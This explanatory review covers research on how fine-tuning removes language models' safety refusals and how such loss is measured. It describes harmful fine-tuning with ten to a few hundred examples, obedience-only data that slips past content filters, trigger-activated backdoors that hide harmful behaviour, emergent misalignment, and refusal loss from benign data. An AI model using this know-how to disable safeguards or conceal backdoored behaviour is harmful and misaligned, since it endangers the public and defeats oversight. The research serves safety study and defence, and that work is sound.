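# How fine-tuning removes a language model's refusals and exposes private data

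## How a model learns to refuse, and what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers. The general model has usually been through safety alignment, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests and requests for other people's private details. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that ten examples could be enough.

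Whether fine-tuning removes refusals is a separate question from whether it exposes data that the refusals were protecting, since a model can lose its refusals and still contain no private data. The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. Harmful fine-tuning uses data chosen to remove refusals, while benign fine-tuning uses ordinary task data, with no harmful content and no intent to weaken safety.

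### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name. This objective does not train the model to refuse requests. Given a question, a model that has only been pre-trained continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely, and those data may include weapon instructions or somebody's home address.

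In the next stage, instruction tuning, people write prompts with good answers, and the developers train the model to produce those answers. The standard account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI turned its pre-trained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors took part, and the dataset for this stage held roughly 13,000 prompts.

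Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then works from people's judgements of answers that the model has produced. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a less preferred answer y₂, the reward model's loss is

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

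where r is the score that the reward model gives and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The language model then answers fresh prompts, and an algorithm shifts its weights towards answers that score highly. A penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the instruction-tuned version, which keeps it near its starting point.

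Even with that penalty, the new training eroded some older skills. In 2022, the team found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on certain public language tests, and they greatly reduced the losses by mixing pre-training text back into the reinforcement learning.

Newer recipes vary the later stages. For Olmo 3, the developers added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

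### A refusal is an answer

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they prioritized helpfulness over refusal, even when a request might be harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work. Developers have since made those decisions largely by adding refusals to the same kinds of training data. In instruction tuning, the harmful request is the prompt and a refusal is the target answer; such examples are called safety data. In preference training, the refusal is the better answer of the pair. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes both uses. The researchers sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself, and formed a pair when the samples included both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer.

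Safety data can be a small part of the instruction-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 recipe, which it reused, has 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples. CoCoNot, a safety dataset, supplies 10,957 of them, or about 0.5 percent.

A refusal is learned text. The model generates "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" one token at a time, from the same weights and by the same calculation as any other answer. A provider may run separate filters around the model, but no separate component inside it blocks access to forbidden information. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's o3 model two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. The model answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the one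 that sounded more malicious. The weights contained the information both times, and the wording of the prompt determined whether the model provided it.

That brittleness led OpenAI to change its method for GPT-5. In its reinforcement learning for safety, the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. A partial answer that keeps to general information can get a substantial reward, and so can a refusal that offers alternatives. This also affects measurement, because a model trained this way can respond safely to a doubtful request without refusing it.

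### What the fine-tuning objective asks for

A customer who fine-tunes such a model usually applies the method of the instruction-tuning stage again, with new examples. Qi and colleagues write the objective as

minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ −log p( aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ ),  for i = 1 to m

Here m is the number of training examples. In example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions that a chatbot's user normally does not see), uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the target answer. θ denotes the aligned model's weights before fine-tuning, and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ) is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to the target answer, given the system prompt and the user's message.

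That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each predicted from the prompts and the tokens before it. If the target has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.729, and its negative logarithm is about 0.32. At 0.1 per token, the probability is 0.001 and the negative logarithm is about 6.9. Minimising the sum therefore means making the target answers likely, and the answers to which the model currently gives a low probability add the most to the sum.

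Training lowers the sum in small steps. For each small group of examples, called a batch, the software computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss L rises fastest, and takes a gradient step in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, the weights θ become θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. A dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 50 gives 20 steps per epoch, so three epochs take 60 steps.

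The sum includes only the customer's examples. It has no term for the refusals that the model learned earlier, and no penalty like the one in RLHF for drifting from the aligned model. If the customer's data contain no harmful requests, a model that loses its refusals can score as well as one that keeps them. Fine-tuning will not necessarily remove the refusals, but the standard objective does not directly favor keeping them.

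### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. For a large model this is expensive, and each customer ends up with a complete copy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W₀ + BA

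where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Only A and B receive gradient steps. B starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as before.

A square matrix of width 12,288, the size in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while A and B together have 98,304 when r = 4. By adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices this way, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Quality matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tested.

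Freezing the original weights, W₀, doesn't protect the refusals, because the model computes its output from the sum W₀ + BA, and a small addition can change which answer is most likely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, and harmfulness rose in all four combinations. Because W₀ itself doesn't change, anyone who holds the original model can undo the fine-tuning exactly by subtracting BA.

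### Who controls what

People who want to fine-tune a model get access to it in one of two ways. One is a fine-tuning API, a service in which customers upload data and the provider trains the model without releasing its weights. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, which the company has since moved to close, the only training setting customers could choose was the number of epochs, and they received an address to which they could send prompts. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes how such services generally divide control. The user decides what data to upload, while the provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, can filter or alter the data, and runs the finished model on its own servers. The provider can therefore intervene before, during and after training. It is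 also responsible for any harmful output, because its own API delivers that output.

With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and retrain, all of that control passes to the user. The developer cannot inspect the fine-tuning data, add safety examples, or test or withdraw the resulting model. Researchers in this area usually study Meta's Llama models. Olmo 3 is fully open, meaning its training data and intermediate versions are also public. This helps researchers trace where a behaviour came from, but the user still controls the fine-tuned copy.

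### The measures

Researchers test a model's refusals by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited, including privacy violation. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (complete fulfilment). Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

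The attack success rate is the looser and more common term. It is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, but the judge and threshold vary from study to study. *DataShield* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score answers on a five-point scale and counts a 4 or a 5 as a success, so its rate is at least as high as Qi's rule would give for the same scores. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses no scale and reports the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labels harmful.

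Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that identifies a person, such as an email address or social security number. Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce specific training data when suitably prompted. Developers try to limit it by filtering the data before training. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, removed PII from the customer prompts they used to train InstructGPT. A refusal rate does not measure memorisation, because a model that declines every request for an address may have memorised thousands of addresses or none.

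### Why rates from different studies do not line up

Qi and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers, from before and after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, through five detectors. The figures are the percentage of answers each detector flagged.

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0 | 1.5 |
| Detoxify | 0 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0 | 10.3 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 4.6 | 77.0 |
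| GPT-4 judge, score of 5 | 1.8 | 88.8 |

The first three look mainly for toxic or explicit language, so they can miss politely worded instructions for fraud. The phrase search treats an answer as harmful unless it contains wording typical of refusals, so it misses a set of smuggling instructions that includes the word "illegal". GPT-4 agreed most closely with human raters. When the researchers reduced the scores to harmful or not, its agreement was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the full five-point scale, it was only 0.54.

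Later work gives less reason to trust any single judge. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts and finds that the judges' accuracy is often close to chance. Accuracy would be higher on typical output, because people labelled only answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out refusals that are easy to judge.

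Fine-tuning can also make a model's safety harder to measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe rose from 27% to 49%. But models trained on this task tended to reply to safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of those meaningless replies. The choice of test requests can matter as much. The team also trained a Llama model on school mathematics, and it became safer than the original on one set of harmful requests but less safe on another.

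Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They study prompt attacks, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, so success rates of 80% in one study and 40% in another do not show that the first method did twice the damage.

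Comparisons within one study are more reliable when the requests and the judge are the same before and after training, though chance still affects the results. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, two runs that differed only in the random seed gave harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82. A gap of a few points between single runs may therefore be due to chance, but a rise from 1.8% to 88.8% is far too large to explain that way.

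## Removing refusals with a few harmful examples

The rise from 1.8% to 88.8% came from harmful fine-tuning, in which each training example usually pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies. Fine-tuning counts as harmful because of the data's purpose, so a dataset with no offensive content also qualifies if somebody designed it to make the model obey.

### Jailbreaks, backdoors and emergent misalignment

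A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the refusals remain for other users. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the resulting copy complies even with plainly worded requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tried both methods on Meta's Llama 2 chat models in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. With a simple jailbreak prompt, the original models still refused between 35% and 55% of harmful requests. The fine-tuned version of the largest model refused about 1% without the jailbreak and none with it.

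An attacker can use fine-tuning to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model will then look safe to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the trigger, the backdoored model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on their test requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When they added the trigger to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%. Harmful fine-tuning without a backdoor is easier to detect, because the model complies with harmful test requests even when they contain no trigger.

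Emergent misalignment is a broader change than the loss of refusals, because the model may give harmful answers even to people who didn't ask for them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as narrow fine-tuning that leads to broad, though uneven, misalignment. In the best-known case, first released in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

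### Ten harmful examples

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues tested how little harmful data it takes to remove refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model trainable only through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion weights. They trained separate copies of each on 10, 50 and 100 examples for five epochs. Each example paired a harmful request with a harmful answer, and the researchers checked by hand that all the examples were harmful.

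They gave each copy their 330 test requests, none of which appeared in the training data, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. They gave each model the same system prompt before and after training, so a change of prompt cannot explain the difference. The middle columns of this table give the harmfulness rate.

| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Gradient steps (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
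| None | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% | 5 |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% | 25 |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% | 50 |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The rate of harmful responses was only three percentage points higher with 100 examples.

The step counts in the last column follow from the batch size. The researchers trained Llama for five epochs in batches of ten, with one gradient step per batch, so ten examples take five steps in all. Fifty examples take 25 steps, and 100 take 50. Because more examples also meant more steps, the table alone can't show whether the extra examples or the extra steps raised Llama's rate from 50% to 80%.

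Ten examples changed how the models responded to hundreds of new requests, on subjects from malware to political campaigning, so the models did more than memorise ten bad answers.

Qi and colleagues kept most of their test requests private, but they also ran the models on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. After training on 100 examples, the attack success rate rose from 0.4% to 85.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from zero to 95.6% for Llama. Both tests show that the models had largely stopped refusing, but they don't reliably show which model was easier to break, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had done worse than Llama on the private requests.

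### Ten examples with nothing toxic in them

For a second experiment, the same team wrote ten examples that taught the model to put obedience to the user first but contained no toxic or sensitive content. The harmfulness rate started at zero for both models and changed as follows.

| Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 68.2% |

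GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached 88.8% after five epochs on openly harmful examples. Here it needed more training to reach nearly the same rate. Llama had lost most of its refusals by the third epoch.

The examples taught the models nothing about fraud or malware. Their later answers on those subjects drew on earlier training, and the fine-tuning only stopped them from refusing. A filter that looks for harmful content can miss such data.

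The researchers phrased their test requests to match the training examples and used the same standing instructions throughout. The original models' rate stayed at zero under that phrasing, so the phrasing alone did not remove the refusals. But the 87.3% was measured only on requests that matched the training format, and the rate for requests worded differently could be lower.

### The parallel studies of 2023

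Several other groups reached the same conclusion within weeks of each other. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each. On 200 new requests, the original models gave prohibited answers 0% to 25.5% of the time, and the retrained models did so 98.0% to 99.5% of the time. Meta had used about 100,000 examples, a thousand times as many, in the safety training of the Llama 2 models in this group.

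Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Fifty examples produced a violation rate of 93.0%, 100 produced 99.5%, and 500 produced 100%. The test requests came from three subject areas that the training data had left out. The training examples were single question-and-answer pairs in English, but the effect carried over to other languages and to longer conversations. On translated requests, fine-tuning raised the same model's violation rate from about 19% to 98.5% in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

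In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on 340 examples. The number of harmful answers to 59 test requests rose from 4 (6.8%) to 56 (94.9%). They estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for preparing the data.

Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 further requests on more complex and dangerous subjects, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 still refused six of them when asked directly. It complied with all six over a longer conversation, in which the original GPT-4 continued to refuse.

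Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion weights, using LoRA on a single graphics processor for less than $200. Of 783 harmful requests they had compiled, the original model refused 744 and the fine-tuned model refused 5. They withheld their dataset and exact method to make misuse harder, so their result shows that removing refusals from a large model is cheap, but not how few examples it takes.

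The following year, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that stripping safety training took even less computing time: 30 minutes for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model and one minute for the 8-billion-weight one, again on one processor. The result is an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of the model can attach to it.

### Newer models

Developers have changed their safety training since 2023, so the early results might no longer apply. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, come closest to repeating the original experiment on later models. They took six open-weight models from four families, including versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, and trained them on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds for each amount. Before this training, the models refused at least 91% of harmful requests. After training on 100 examples,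 the refusal rate was at most 6% in every run, and Llama Guard rated 84% to 98% of the answers unsafe.

With fewer examples, the outcome depended on the model, because the number needed to remove refusals varied. Ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, looked for the worst outcome an attacker could reach. They tested 21 open-weight models, each with up to about eight billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.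 These are the highest scores from a long search, and a single attempt would often score lower.

The team then ran a smaller search on two larger models, using 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. The eight-billion-weight models from the same families had reached 0.81 and 0.83 under harmful LoRA training, so the results show no sign that size protects a model.

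The effect is less clear for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), one type of harmful fine-tuning lowered refusal rates by 62.3% in instruction-tuned models and by 45.3% in reasoning models. The reasoning models had weaker refusals to begin with, so their smaller drop is not clear evidence of greater resistance.

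OpenAI also removed the refusals from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to estimate the harm that a hostile user could do with it. The company added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly 0%, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). This is good evidence that a determined user can remove a recent model's refusals, but it does not show whether ten examples would be enough.

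In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to remove refusals from the closed models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku.

The early findings therefore carry over well to open-weight models released up to about the middle of 2025. There is less evidence on closed models, and the latest one tested is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Whether the findings apply to the leading closed models of late 2026 depends largely on whether customers can fine-tune them.

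### Whether the model stays capable

A model that complies with everything is of little use to an attacker if the training has also ruined its other abilities. The four groups that published in 2023 all checked for this with general tests unrelated to harmful requests. The tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversational answers from 1 to 10.

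| Study | Model and training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful examples | MT-Bench | 8.00 | 7.46 |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten obedience examples | MT-Bench | 8.00 | 6.62 |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4, 340 harmful examples | MMLU | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, 100 harmful examples | Average of six tests | 55.8 | 55.1 |
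| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, undisclosed data | MMLU | 62% | 63% |

Most of the changes are small, except in the model that Qi and colleagues trained for obedience, which fell to about the level of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. On a set of legal tasks, their other fine-tuned model got better at naming the right case in free text, from 3.8% to 7.5%, but worse at a yes-or-no task about causation, from 70.9% to 59.8%.

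Capability can collapse if the attacker ignores it. When Hossain and colleagues chose the settings for Qwen3-8B purely to maximise harmfulness, its accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell from 59% to 18%. The model still scored as harmful, but it would have been a poor assistant for any purpose. Their main results therefore include only settings that reduce a model's original capability score by no more than a tenth. The 0.74 minimum holds under that limit, so an attacker who takes some care can remove the refusals and keep most of the ability.

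However, general tests don't measure skill at harmful tasks. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* points out that fewer refusals are necessary for harmful capability but don't guarantee it. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous will be no better at it after it stops refusing.

### Whether the judges can be trusted

The large increases in harmful answers also appear when people judge the answers. GPT-4's verdicts agreed only moderately with people's on the exact five-point score, but the two sets of scores ranked answers in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.84. The parallel studies also relied less on automated judges. One member of Zhan's team labelled the GPT-4 answers without knowing which model had written them. Two annotators rated the answers from Yang and colleagues' 13-billion-weight Llama model and placed 76% of them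 in the most harmful of five grades. A person also read all 886 answers that Lermen and colleagues collected with their own requests, to catch refusals that a phrase search had missed.

Automated scoring that counts every missing refusal as a harmful answer tends to overstate the damage. Lee and colleagues compared a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard's classifications of 91,090 answers, and the two differed on 9,653 of them, about 11%. In 92% of those cases, the search found no refusal but Llama Guard classified the answer as safe.

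Some answers also look harmful but contain nothing that anyone could use. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which fine-tuned models on 30 harmful examples, added a second judge to identify such answers. Correcting errors like these could lower the figures somewhat. But even if a tenth of the worst scores that GPT-4 gave the ten-example model were wrong, the model's harmfulness rate would still be about 80%, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning.

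A harder problem is that the scores reported by Qi and colleagues do not reflect how serious the resulting harm would be, as they acknowledge. Their test's 11 categories include tailored financial advice and political campaigning alongside malware and physical harm. The four test requests that the original GPT-4 answered for Zhan and colleagues were among the milder ones, such as tax advice and an article promoting gambling. The 88.8% reported by Qi and colleagues measures how readily the model breaks the rules, and an answer about gambling counts as much as one about weapons.

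## Losing refusals by training on ordinary data

Developers who do benign fine-tuning do not intend to weaken a model's refusals. Someone who trains a model on school mathematics has no reason to expect that it will also become more likely to help with fraud. The developer will most likely check the model's mathematics, which does improve. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose developer trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions. If fine-tuning has weakened the chatbot's refusals, the students may discover this before the developer does.

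### One pass through public datasets

In 2023, the same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single epoch on two widely used datasets, Alpaca from Stanford University and Dolly from the company Databricks. Both consist of general instructions with helpful answers. The researchers also connected Llama to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for models that handle images. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama, so careless training can't explain its results. The table gives the harmfulness rate on their 330 test requests.

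| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 105 answers with the worst possible score, up from about 18. Training on ten harmful examples had a much larger effect, with 88.8% of answers getting that score, but thousands of developers might train on data like Alpaca without considering the risk.

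The damage was uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning among the weaker categories for both models and all the datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered those subjects less well, or that the pre-training text may have been unbalanced.

They also trained Llama on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend. Both changes generally made the model more harmful, possibly because larger and less stable steps move the weights further from the aligned model. Training for more epochs did not reliably make it more harmful. The researchers think this is because a model trained for too long on one dataset also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

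### A hundred ordinary examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger effect with much less data. They trained two newer open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), on samples from Alpaca. They used Qi and colleagues' test requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and averaged each result over two random seeds. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to see what else the training had changed.

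| Training on Alpaca | Llama 3.1: attack success | Llama 3.1: MMLU | Qwen2.5: attack success | Qwen2.5: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The 75.4% is the most striking figure in the recent literature on benign fine-tuning, but it should be read alongside the MMLU scores. Training on a hundred examples lowered Llama's score on this general exam by almost 14 points, and training on 5,000 left it barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The training was harsh for such a small dataset and damaged far more than the refusals, so a developer who ran even a basic check would notice that something had gone wrong.

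General damage can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen lost fewer than five points on MMLU and still complied with 63.6% of the harmful requests. Training on 100 examples from Dolly had a similar effect, raising the compliance rate to 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals mainly to changes in the network's last layers.

With LoRA, the same number of Alpaca examples left both models slightly safer than before. The LoRA runs used a different learning rate and batch size, so the protection may not come from LoRA alone. The protection also weakened as the number of examples grew. At 5,000 examples, the rate for Llama had reached 44.8%, while its MMLU score had fallen by only about three points, a drop that a developer could easily overlook.

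Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss of refusals. Training Llama on another 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals brought its attack success rate down to zero, but full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%. A version trained on 256 additional refusals also started at zero and ended at 85.7%, a higher rate than that of the model with no extra safety training.

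### The same data in nine languages

Hardly any of this work covers languages other than English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used an AI model to generate 1,000 ordinary English question-and-answer pairs, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages, including Chinese and Irish. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language, with three random seeds. Including variations, the study covers 357 models.

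The researchers measured refusals with SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 harmful requests that comes with an automated judge to decide whether the model complied. They ran the test in English and in the language of the training data, using translations that native speakers had reviewed. The next table shows how often the three smallest models complied in English. The milder and stronger settings differ in how much weight the LoRA addition gets relative to the frozen model.

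| Model, with compliance before training | Training language | Milder settings | Stronger settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (30.2%) | English | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| | Portuguese | 36.8% | 72.0% |
| | Hindi | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (34.5%) | English | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| | Portuguese | 42.1% | 49.5% |
| | Hindi | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (83.2%) | English | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| | Portuguese | 68.6% | 72.5% |
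| | Hindi | 46.0% | 36.5% |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the models change under both settings. This holds for most rows, but the Llama model trained mildly in English moved by only half a point, a negligible change. The Qwen model refused more after training, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it may have got worse at everything.

Testing only in English could badly mislead a developer. A larger Gemma model, with four billion weights, barely changed in English tests after English training, and it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in other languages. But the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model. Across the study, about two thirds of the models trained and tested in another language showed a larger relative increase in compliance than the same model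 trained and tested in English.

Translation errors explain little of this. Native speakers rated 17% of a sample of the Irish training data as inaccurate but no more than 2% in any other language, and the Irish models were unusual in several ways. But the other languages had widely different effects despite similar translation quality. Scores on a short version of MMLU had no consistent relationship with compliance either. As compliance with harmful requests increased, the score rose in the smallest Gemma model and fell in the smallest Llama model.

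### Models for medicine, law and customer service

Laboratory experiments with Alpaca don't show what happens to the specialised models that people deploy. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, along with the general models they were built from and some adaptations that the team made under controlled conditions. Safety changed by large amounts, and models often became safer on some tests and less safe on others, so the verdict could depend on which test was used. The paper criticises the common practice of assessing only the original model and assuming that its safety carries over to the fine-tuned version.

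*SafeTune* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers fine-tuned four models with three to eight billion weights on up to five kinds of data (mathematics, code, general instructions, medicine and law) and evaluated them all the same way. Safety changed in many of the 16 combinations of model and data, but the changes depended on both. Training on code affected some models and made almost no difference to another. The researchers combined seven tests of refusal into one score, but the individual tests conflicted enough to reverse the conclusion for a Llama model trained on medical data. They recommend measuring the safety of every deployed model, because the subject of the training data is not enough to predict the change.

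Results for medical models also vary. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with general-purpose counterparts and finds no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Because these are finished models from different developers, the comparison can't separate the effect of medical text from everything else the developers did, but it does show that a medical model need not lose its refusals.

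*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports the experiment closest to everyday business use. It trained open models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service. Before training, the models gave strong refusals to 42.6% of SORRY-Bench requests on average. After training, the figure fell to single digits, and it fell furthest when the messages still contained personal information.

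### Which ordinary examples do the most damage

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, and in 2024 He, Xia and Henderson tried to identify them. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary of the result, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken refusals the most. These formats are unrelated to dangerous subjects, so a developer checking the data for offensive content would see no cause for concern.

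That finding suggested that removing a few unusual examples might make fine-tuning safe, if those examples caused most of the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by how strongly each should conflict with safety, then training Llama 3.1 on the 100 that each method ranked lowest. The attack success rate was 52.7% under one method and 66.7% under the other, compared with 76.2% for randomly chosen examples.

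The choice of examples affected how much of its refusal behavior the model lost, but even the best selection left the model complying with more than half of the harmful requests. The rankings were not fully reliable either. For the version of Llama with 10,000 extra refusals, the examples one method ranked safest did more damage than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). The random examples did about as much harm here as in the main experiment with full fine-tuning, and careful selection might help more under gentler training.

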